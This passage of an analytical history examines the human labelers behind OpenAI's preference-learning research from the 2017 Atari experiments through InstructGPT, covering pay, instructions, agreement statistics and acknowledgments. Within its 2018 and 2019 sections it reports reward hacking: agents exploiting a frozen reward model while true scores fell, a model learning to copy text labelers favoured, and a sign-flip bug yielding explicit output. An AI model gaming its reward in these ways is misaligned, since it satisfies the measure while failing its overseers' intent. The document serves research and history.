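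The $36 estimate is based on 3.6 seconds per judgment, or about 0.7 cents each. At five seconds, the slow end of the range the researchers reported, 5,000 judgments would take almost seven hours and cost about $50. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced part of the work in the public code project *learning from human preferences*, needed about an hour for 500 judgments on Enduro. At that speed, 5,000 would cost more than $70. None of these figures includes recruitment, the five minutes of play beforehand or time waiting for clips. The $36 estimate also uses the legal minimum wage, because Christiano and colleagues did not report what they paid.

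An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, and nobody could afford to have a person score all of it. The contractors' 5,500 pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total, and the reward model estimated the rewards for the rest. This saving was central to the paper's argument, which would hold even at twice the price.

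Two of the three peer reviewers considered the method a small step beyond earlier work on learning from comparisons. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described its key contribution as scaling such learning up to deep reinforcement learning. In the earlier studies it followed most closely, people judged whole runs. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies, using less than ten times as much human time. The claimed advance was therefore largely a saving in labor, which may be one reason later accounts give the labor so little space.

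### Names in 2017, none in 2018

The paper's acknowledgments thank Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards, Heather Tran "and other contractors" for the data used to train the agents. This puts the paper at "named", the highest of the four levels, above the technical histories that cite it. The conference version omits the $36 footnote but keeps the names. Neither version gives the number of other contractors.

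A year later, some of the same researchers published *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). On nine Atari games, they first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improved it with comparisons. The oracle made most of the comparisons, but contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labeled some of the runs. A full run needed 6,800 labels, or about nine hours' work at the contractors' rate of 750 an hour.

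This time the labelers' own ideas about good play did more harm than good. Human feedback beat the oracle only in Beamrider, and it was clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Random labeling mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, further lowered performance in that game but had little effect in most others.

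Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures to labelers' attempts to shape the agent's behavior, the same kind of judgment that had worked on Enduro. But the researchers' instructions may also be partly to blame. They report telling contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, as in 2017. The 2017 instructions also listed hitting the ball as the first aim of Breakout and called any visible death "definitely bad". If the 2018 contractors read the same text, they were following instructions in some of the cases where they seem to have been shaping behavior on their own.

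People were still useful for catching agents that exploited the reward model's errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three games, the agent learned to collect high predicted rewards while its real score collapsed. They found no lasting problem like this when labeling continued during training, because a labeler could mark down the exploit soon after it appeared.

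Their paper describes the labeling but names none of the labelers. The acknowledgments name three people who helped set up the human experiments, then thank "the feedback annotators for their many hours of meticulous work". The game tester whose play the agents imitated is also unnamed.

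## The summarization projects of 2019 and 2020

After games and robots, OpenAI applied the method to text in two projects, a year apart, that both involved summarizing Reddit posts. The 2019 model mostly copied sentences out of the post, while the 2020 models wrote summaries that labelers preferred to those written by the posters. Between the two projects, OpenAI took over much of the training and supervision of its labelers, which the researchers described as part of their method. They also changed the models and the training procedure, so the effect of managing labelers differently is hard to isolate.

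### 2019: labels through an interface

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and one in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, because after reading a long post they could judge four summaries of it with little extra effort.

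The researchers reached these labelers through the vendor Scale AI's software. Their program sent Scale a text with four outputs and got back the number of the one the labeler chose. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and a set of example comparisons they had made themselves. For summaries, they collected labels throughout training, as in 2017. Labels typically came back in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

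Scale AI handled quality control. Its *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes the difficulty as keeping up quality "without having labelers check each other's work". OpenAI wanted labels too quickly for such checks, at a rate Scale AI put at about 5,000 an hour. Instead, a few trusted labelers learned the task and answered many questions. Scale AI kept the questions on which they agreed, mixed them unmarked into the freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

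This system mainly compared freelancers with the trusted labelers, and only sometimes with the researchers. If the trusted labelers shared a bad habit, freelancers with the same habit would pass. The system also required extra work. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that their published label counts leave out the answers to test questions and the discarded work of poor labelers. In a short training run, they write, this uncounted work could easily exceed the labels they used.

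The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how often the labelers agreed with the authors. According to the main text, the authors agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. A table in the appendix gives those two figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other, and puts agreement between authors and labelers at 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. In both accounts, the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

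The table is probably right, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error. If so, labelers agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the authors, as would be expected if the labelers shared a standard that the authors did not. But the gap is only eight points, and the margin of error on the lower figure is five points.

### Why labelers chose copied text

Under the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately, and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it contained information that wasn't in the post. The instructions didn't mention copying, and a sentence copied whole from a post is almost always faithful to it.

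GPT-2 sometimes copied text even before this training. These summaries were accurate, so labelers tended to choose them. The reward model then learned to score copied text highly, and reinforcement learning made copying more common. After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It tended to skip openings such as "hi" or "okay, so", but GPT-2 also skipped them before this training.

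Copying made the summaries more accurate. Of the 30 summaries of Reddit posts checked from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with eight from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, because the latter often swapped names or joined sentences incorrectly.

Labelers preferred the copying model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts, and they preferred even the post's first three sentences 97% of the time. Accuracy does not explain these preferences, because OpenAI's researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work as fast as possible and used the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". It did not say how Scale paid them, so it is unclear whether they had a financial reason to hurry.

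Some of the human-written summaries were also poor. One Reddit user wrote several paragraphs about how deeply the musician Emma Blackery's songs affected them and summarized the post as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Even a careful labeler could prefer copied sentences to that summary.

The same workforce did well on the two style tasks. About 5,000 choices were enough, and labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. "Positive and happy" is easier to explain in a sentence than how to weigh an omission in a summary against an error, which Ziegler and colleagues themselves found hard to do consistently.

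### The flipped reward sign

One training run on the happiness task went badly wrong. During training, the language model was supposed to maximize

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation *y* of a passage *x*. The rest is the penalty for drifting from the original model: it compares how likely the continuation is under the model in training, π, and under the original, ρ, and β sets its strength.

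While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which included a penalty for drifting. This would normally have produced gibberish, because the model would have been rewarded for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty within the reward, so the penalty still worked as usual. In effect, the model was maximizing −*r* minus the usual penalty, so it learned to produce fluent text that the reward model scored as low as possible.

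The labeling instructions determined what that text would be. Labelers had to choose the most positive continuation, but they also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as telling people to give such text very low ratings, although labelers gave no ratings and only picked the best of four continuations. The reward model had learned the rule from their choices. With the sign reversed, the language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

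The episode has since become a popular story. Writer opens the video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* by blaming a typo by one OpenAI researcher. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the episode to a bug and blame no individual. As a remedy, they suggest a mechanism that would let any labeler stop a training run, like the "Andon cord" that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. The suggestion depends on labelers being able to see the output getting worse while the researchers slept. Through Scale's interface, however, labelers could send back only a choice among four texts.

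### 2020: training and supervising labelers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the mismatch between what labelers rewarded and what researchers wanted. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons on their own.

OpenAI recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. According to its announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged. This removed one possible reason for labelers to rush.

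The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions included a glossary of Reddit slang and listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. The researchers gave no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another, and wrote that this weighing was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

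OpenAI paid new labelers to practice on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

In the main work, labelers read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues called these notes "naive interpretations". People who have already read a post can fill gaps in a vague summary without noticing. For example, one woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. A summary of her post said only that she thought she would turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Someone who read the summary first would not know the post was about dress shopping.

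Labelers then read the post and marked a nine-point scale to show which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers trained the reward model on the preferences alone and used the confidence ratings to select the data for choosing among reward models. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they could expect the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time, and they kept only the labels above it.

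The researchers supervised the labelers throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a pool that others also judged, and researchers could show labelers where they had disagreed. Labelers asked questions and discussed hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours, had occasional one-on-one video calls about disagreements, and fired the lowest performers. They also put similar comparisons into most batches to see whether the labelers' standards were drifting, and found little sign of it.

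This work took far more time than the 2017 experiments. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and labelers spent thousands of hours producing the training data. Even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of game clips in 2017.

Labelers also helped test the reward model. Some made small edits to improve existing summaries, and others compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. The larger reward model preferred the edited versions almost as often as this second group did. In one summary, a labeler changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the reward model's score rose by 0.64.

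### Agreement with the researchers

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons that both groups had judged, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four points respectively, so the labelers were not necessarily more reliable than the researchers.

These figures look much better than the 2019 ones, but choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four. A rough way to compare them is to ask how far agreement rose from chance toward perfection:

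$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| Reddit summaries | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance | Share of the way to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers and labelers | 38% (appendix) or 46% (main text) | 25% | 17% or 28% |
| 2019 | Researchers with each other | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| 2020 | Researchers and labelers | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 46% |

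By this measure, the researchers agreed with each other about as much in both years, but the labelers agreed with the researchers much more in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because different models wrote the summaries and the 2020 figures exclude ties. Across the whole 2020 training set, the researchers estimated their agreement with labelers at 73%, which is 46% of the way to perfect agreement and still well above the 2019 level.

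Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the task was hard. Seven labelers compared the summary about the "blubbering baby" with one that covered more of the post but included a false claim that the woman had doubts about trying on dresses. Four chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%.

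Combining several people's labels also helped. Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the three had erred independently, the majority would have agreed with the researcher about 81% of the time:

$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

So on some pairs, labelers agreed with each other but not with the researcher, either because they shared a habit or because the researcher's choice was unusual. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

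### How much the labelers' management explains

In 2020, labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. The best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached about 70%, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for length. Labelers tended to favor longer summaries, and their models learned to do the same despite better supervision. OpenAI reports that the models came to write the longest summaries allowed.

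The judges in the 2020 evaluation again came from the workforce that had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can satisfy its labelers without doing what the researchers want. The 2020 evaluation is more convincing than the 2019 one because labelers agreed with researchers on 73% of the comparisons behind the main result.

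Some of the evidence concerns the labels alone, so better models cannot account for it. In 2019, labelers overwhelmingly preferred a Reddit post's opening sentences to the human-written summary, but labelers in 2020 rated simple copying of Reddit posts poorly. Stiennon and colleagues also found that labelers chose the summary that copied more 58% of the time, and researchers 62% of the time, so labelers no longer favored copying more than the researchers did. Stricter filtering of the Reddit data, which removed very short summaries among others, may explain part of the change.

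The 2020 labelers, like those in 2019, preferred a news article's first three sentences to its official summary, so the researchers examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 official summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. OpenAI may therefore have been too quick in 2019 to blame the preference on labelers' haste.

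It is harder to say how much the better labels improved the finished models, because the researchers made several other changes:

- **Starting point.** The main 2019 model went straight from general text to reinforcement learning. The 2020 models first learned to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this too, with Scale's labelers, and whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. Much of the reduction in copying could therefore have happened without new labelers.
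- **Model size.** The 2020 models were larger and had a newer design. Doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, going from 774 million to 1.3 billion parameters would add little more than one point, so size alone probably doesn't explain the smaller model's success.
- **Algorithm.** The researchers separated two networks that had shared parameters in 2019, and a direct test showed that this helped.
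- **Batches.** Labelers now judged large batches of summaries between rounds of training, instead of responding within half an hour.

The move to collecting labels in batches was partly a change in how OpenAI managed labelers. In 2019, a poor labeler's answers could enter the training data before Scale caught the problem. Working in batches gave researchers time to check labels and talk to the labelers. The number of labels can't explain much of the difference in results, since the 60,000 choices among four summaries in 2019 carried at least as much information as the 65,000 choices between two in 2020.

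Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with researchers did not improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. But all these labelers had passed the training, and OpenAI had fired the weakest. The result shows that screened labelers' imperfect judgments were still useful, but it is weak evidence that labeler quality was unimportant, because it doesn't show how labelers without the training would have done.

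There is fairly good evidence that closer management improved the labels, but how much it contributed to the improvement in the models is unknown. Measuring that would have required training identical models on the labels of two groups, one supervised as in 2019 and the other as in 2020. Neither project did this, and it would have been expensive, because reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor, in addition to the labelers' hours.

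A summary written at the time for AI safety readers, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, put the effort to improve data quality first among the differences from the earlier work. It wrongly implied that the earlier labelers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, when they came through Scale.

Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly easy to decide what makes a good summary, but they did not recommend training labelers to match researchers for every task. They wrote that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and developers should hire labelers from the groups the technology affects.

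### The labelers and the person who helped hire them

Twenty-one of the roughly 80 contractors on the project answered an optional, anonymous demographic survey. About 62% of respondents were women, two-thirds were under 40, and about 85% had a university degree. Americans made up 45% and Filipinos 30%. Those who chose to answer may not resemble the rest of the contractors.

The 2020 paper's acknowledgments thank "all of our contractors" for data that was "essential for training the models in this paper" and name 36 of them, some of whom the InstructGPT paper also thanks. The 2020 paper therefore rates "named" on the four-level scale, although its list covers fewer than half of the people OpenAI hired. Ziegler and colleagues had thanked two people and "many others at Scale" for data collection, but did not identify anyone as a labeler.

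The 2020 acknowledgments begin with Beth Barnes, who was not one of the paper's authors, "for help with labeler hiring and general encouragement". The historical passages by Lambert, Kaufmann, Casper and their colleagues don't mention labeler hiring, though it helped determine whose judgments the reward model would learn.

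## InstructGPT and its forty labelers

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost anything its customers might request, including stories, advertisements, translations and career advice. The 2022 InstructGPT paper is probably the closest public record of how people taught ChatGPT to answer, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. The wider range of requests also made the labelers' work harder. A labeler can check a summary against the original post, but has no such reference for judging whether a joke is cruel or advice is wise.

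### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. They wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, and they screened candidates in four ways:

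1. Candidates flagged prompts and outputs that might provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had flagged the same texts and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs for each of a set of customer prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
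4. Candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively from anonymized data. They could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked about cultural groups, hoping the team as a whole would recognize offensive speech in many communities.

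A test of agreement rejects careless people, but it also rejects careful people who consistently take a different view of what is offensive. A candidate who saw nothing sensitive in political jokes would lose a point for each one, as would a candidate who had not read them. The cutoff allowed for ordinary disagreement, since it was close to the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another in the 2020 summarization project.

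In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) read InstructGPT through psychoanalysis and media studies. They argue that the judgments of OpenAI's researchers passed into the model through the contractors they selected and instructed. They point out that OpenAI's description of onboarding labelers, writing them detailed instructions and answering their questions could almost describe the training of the model. The cutoffs and the instructions support this account of where the standards came from. But Magee and colleagues also call Upwork and Scale AI microtasking platforms, which fits poorly with a small team working full-time. And they give little weight to the question about cultural groups, which the researchers used to look for knowledge they might not have themselves.

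### What labelers and customers supplied

Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the first training step, while customers supplied most for the second and all for the third.

| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Labelers' further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer to every prompt |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine outputs for every prompt |
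| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

By this count, labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for imitation and 20% of those for the reward model. They typed less than the 89% suggests, because the researchers generated many of the prompts from templates. A labeler might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supply five tweets, each marked positive or negative. The researchers could turn this into five training examples, each showing the model four marked tweets and asking about the remaining one.

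The templates also help explain why many of the demonstrations are short. The median answer to a labeler's prompt was 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the median answer to a customer's prompt was 39. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of examples gives about 620,000 tokens of labelers' answers, including those the researchers set aside for validation. Answers to customers' prompts make up about a tenth of these examples but more than a fifth of the text.

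Customers' contribution depended on earlier work by labelers, who wrote prompts that OpenAI used to train the first InstructGPT model, released in beta in early 2021. Some of these prompts had to reflect what prospective customers wanted, which OpenAI knew from their waitlist applications. To keep the applications confidential, one labeler read them and rewrote them as vague tasks, and other labelers wrote prompts based on those tasks.

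Once the first model was available, customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them in a message that it might use their prompts for training. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and removed prompts containing personal information from the training data. The reinforcement learning prompts averaged about six per customer, so they came from roughly 5,200 customers. Labelers had to infer from the prompt alone what its author planned to do with the answer, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

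Ranking was the larger job. Labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so they read between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs for the reward model's training data, or several thousand each if they shared the work equally. In the interface the paper shows, a labeler scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the whole set, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

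Those rankings yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties, which the researchers dropped. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent pieces of evidence. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Nine outputs can stand in 9! = 362,880 orders, so a full ranking of them conveys at most

$$\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$$

bits of information, or the equivalent of about 18 yes-or-no answers, though it produces 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss over them, which gave a ranking of nine outputs the same weight as a ranking of four.

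The paper also includes a rough test of the value of this work. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers then compared the outputs with those of a model trained on the demonstrations, which numbered fewer than 13,000. The FLAN model won 29.8% of these comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the choice of tasks. Public collections consist largely of exercises that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The test is therefore better evidence of the value of examples that resemble real use than of any special skill in the people who wrote them.

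An earlier OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), measured more directly what was gained from labelers' time. The same trained labelers wrote summaries and compared them. Up to about 10,000 labels, collecting only demonstrations worked about as well as collecting a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. With 20,000 labels, the mix was clearly better. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect.

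### How instructions became behavior

The researchers revised the labeling instructions throughout the project. While labelers produced training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed this priority because it better reflected what they really cared about. They had put off teaching the model to refuse requests because the right level of caution differs between applications, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

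InstructGPT consequently did what users asked in most cases, even when the result could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The labelers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so although "human preferences" shaped InstructGPT, they did not necessarily approve of such answers.

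The evaluation instructions left more to the labeler's judgment. Labelers could still rate a more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. The researchers had no rule for borderline cases, so they told labelers to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

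At first, labelers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. A toxic sentence could hurt a person talking to a chatbot but help a programmer train a filter for toxic language. The researchers instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or contained violence, which labelers could usually answer from the text itself.

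InstructGPT's habit of hedging is the clearest hint that an instruction to labelers shaped the model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or a willingness to admit uncertainty, and suspected that labelers therefore favored outputs that hedged and that the reward model learned the same preference.

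The researchers did not test this explanation, which would have required collecting comparisons under different instructions, but it is plausible. If it is correct, the researchers wrote a rule that contributed to the fault, labelers applied it, and training exaggerated the result. The evaluation instructions warn against a related mistake, using the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should correct the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Labelers had to tell honest uncertainty from evasion, but a ranking records only which output they preferred, not why.

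InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts containing few trick questions. In other areas the model needed few examples. It could write a story in French about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, even though at least 96% of the data was in English. The labelers' judgments on English prompts had somehow carried over to French, where they had given very little guidance.

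### Could other people have done the job?

To test whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its 40 labelers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group from the same vendors. These "held-out" labelers produced no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had trained it.

The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on and 50% for random guessing. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a held-out labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler's choice would have.

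These results are good evidence that no individual labeler's quirks dominated the data. OpenAI could probably have replaced eight of its labelers with eight others who had passed the same screening and obtained a similar reward model. The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT, although they had not been selected for agreement with researchers, so the screening apparently did not create that preference. Nor did it apparently produce an unusually uniform team, since the held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labelers did.

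But the two experiments test different things. Held-out labelers compared finished models, one of which, GPT-3, often failed even to attempt the task. People with very different values could agree that an answer is better than a failure to answer. The experiment with five groups used finer distinctions, but all its labelers had passed the same screening and worked under the same researchers. Neither experiment shows what reward model OpenAI would have obtained from a team recruited elsewhere or instructed differently.

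Averages can also hide a dissenting minority. Suppose a reward model predicts four-fifths of labelers correctly 75% of the time and the remaining fifth only 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 48\% = 69.6\%,$$

exactly the figure in the paper. Nothing indicates that InstructGPT's labelers were divided in this way, but the published average could not reveal it. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out test preliminary and say that researchers need to study broader groups and prompts on which people disagree.

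Both tests concern preferences between outputs, and labelers may have differed more in their writing. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an OpenAI paper on training models to criticize summaries, raises the possibility that a model could recognize a labeler by the style of an answer and guess that some labelers' answers contained more flaws than others'. The InstructGPT demonstrations came from labelers who had scored well on a writing test, and the researchers did not compare these demonstrations with anyone else's.

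Labelers are also harder to replace when the work requires expertise. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the knowledge to make, although some used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) drew reviewers from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes writing a critique of a single answer. The 2022 tests provide little evidence of how easily OpenAI could replace people doing that job.

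### Whose preferences, and whose names

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list the groups that influenced the model. The first is the labelers, whose preferences were shaped by their instructions, by being paid and by the people who gave them the job. The second is the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced the model through their prompts, and OpenAI's employees did so indirectly, because the customer waitlist began with them. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences for a model that many other people will use.

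This account of "human feedback" is more candid than any of the historical passages by later authors, and it divides responsibility among several groups. But it describes labelers only collectively, as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Even that description is imprecise, since the nationality figures in the demographic survey correspond to about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Bangladesh is in South Asia, a region missing from the survey's published list of ethnicities.

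The paper's acknowledgments list the labelers by name and thank them as people "without whom this work would not have been possible". The paper therefore reaches "named" on the four-level scale. The list has 40 entries but 39 names, because Rachelle Froyalde appears twice. The training team had about 40 people, so the list may cover nearly all of them, though it does not indicate whether it includes any held-out labelers. Neither Richard Mathenge nor Mophat Okinyi is on it, since they tagged harmful text for OpenAI at Sama.

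Six of the 39 had also appeared in the acknowledgments of the 2020 summarization paper. Comparing the list with those in other OpenAI papers of the period shows how labelers moved between projects:

| Paper | Labelers' task | Labelers named | Also on the InstructGPT list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 36 | 6 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) | Writing and comparing summaries of book passages | 42 | 11 |
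| *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) | Writing and judging critiques | 19 | 1 |

Five people are on the 2020, 2021 and InstructGPT lists: Russell Bernandez, Jennifer Brillo, Emill Jayson Caypuno, Rachelle Froyalde and Morris Stuttard. Jian Ouyang is on the 2020 and InstructGPT lists only. Altogether, 12 of the 39 InstructGPT labelers had worked on at least one of the earlier summarization projects, assuming matching names belong to the same people.

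Histories usually connect these projects through their methods and authors, but the projects also shared labelers. Four of InstructGPT's 20 authors (20%) had co-written the 2020 paper, and six of its 39 named labelers (15%) had labeled data for it. By this measure, the labeling team had almost as much continuity as the research team. The returning labelers had already learned how OpenAI's researchers wanted them to weigh one quality against another. How much of that experience carried over to InstructGPT is unknown.

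OpenAI seems to have kept much of its summarization team together while it built a mostly new team for general prompts. Of the 19 labelers in the critique paper, 17 had worked on the book summaries, but only one, Atresha Singh, is on the InstructGPT list. OpenAI recruited another group for WebGPT, a model that looks up answers on the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) name 35 of the 56 people who worked on that model through Upwork and the vendor Surge AI, and none of those 35 is on the InstructGPT list.

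Ouyang and colleagues name their labelers but do not report how they divided the work, so a few of the 39 may have had far more influence on InstructGPT than the others. For WebGPT, five contractors supplied about half of the data.

### What labelers thought of the work

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about the InstructGPT project. All of them agreed that the instructions were clear. All also agreed that they were glad to have done the task, fifteen of them strongly. All but one found it enjoyable. Seventeen thought the pay was fair and two were neutral. Opinion was most divided on whether the work was repetitive, with six agreeing, seven disagreeing and six neutral. Labelers said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were.

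The paper does not state what OpenAI paid, so readers cannot compare the answers about pay with a wage. Fewer than half of the team may have replied, and people who disliked the job had less reason to do so. Even an anonymous respondent might hesitate to criticize the client. Still, the answers do not support the idea that everyone who labeled for OpenAI was miserable. Accounts of harm to workers at Sama involve a different task and employer, so neither group's experience can be used to judge the other's.

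Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT's contractors the same five questions in three surveys, which produced 41 sets of ratings. The great majority again enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and were glad they had done it. A significant minority found it repetitive. The surveys excluded anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks, which removed people who left during or soon after the trial period. The similar results make InstructGPT's findings more believable, but both projects' surveys probably missed the least satisfied people.

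The WebGPT survey also asked contractors which shortcuts they had found and what tools would help them do the task better. In 2019, OpenAI had guessed from the data that labelers were choosing copied summaries to save time. The WebGPT researchers instead treated contractors as people who knew things about the labeling process that the researchers did not.

Alexej Savreux spoke about labeling under his own name in a 2023 interview with NBC News. The InstructGPT paper had listed him as a labeler a year earlier, so readers could confirm that he had worked on the model.

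## The Kenyan workers who labeled harmful text for OpenAI

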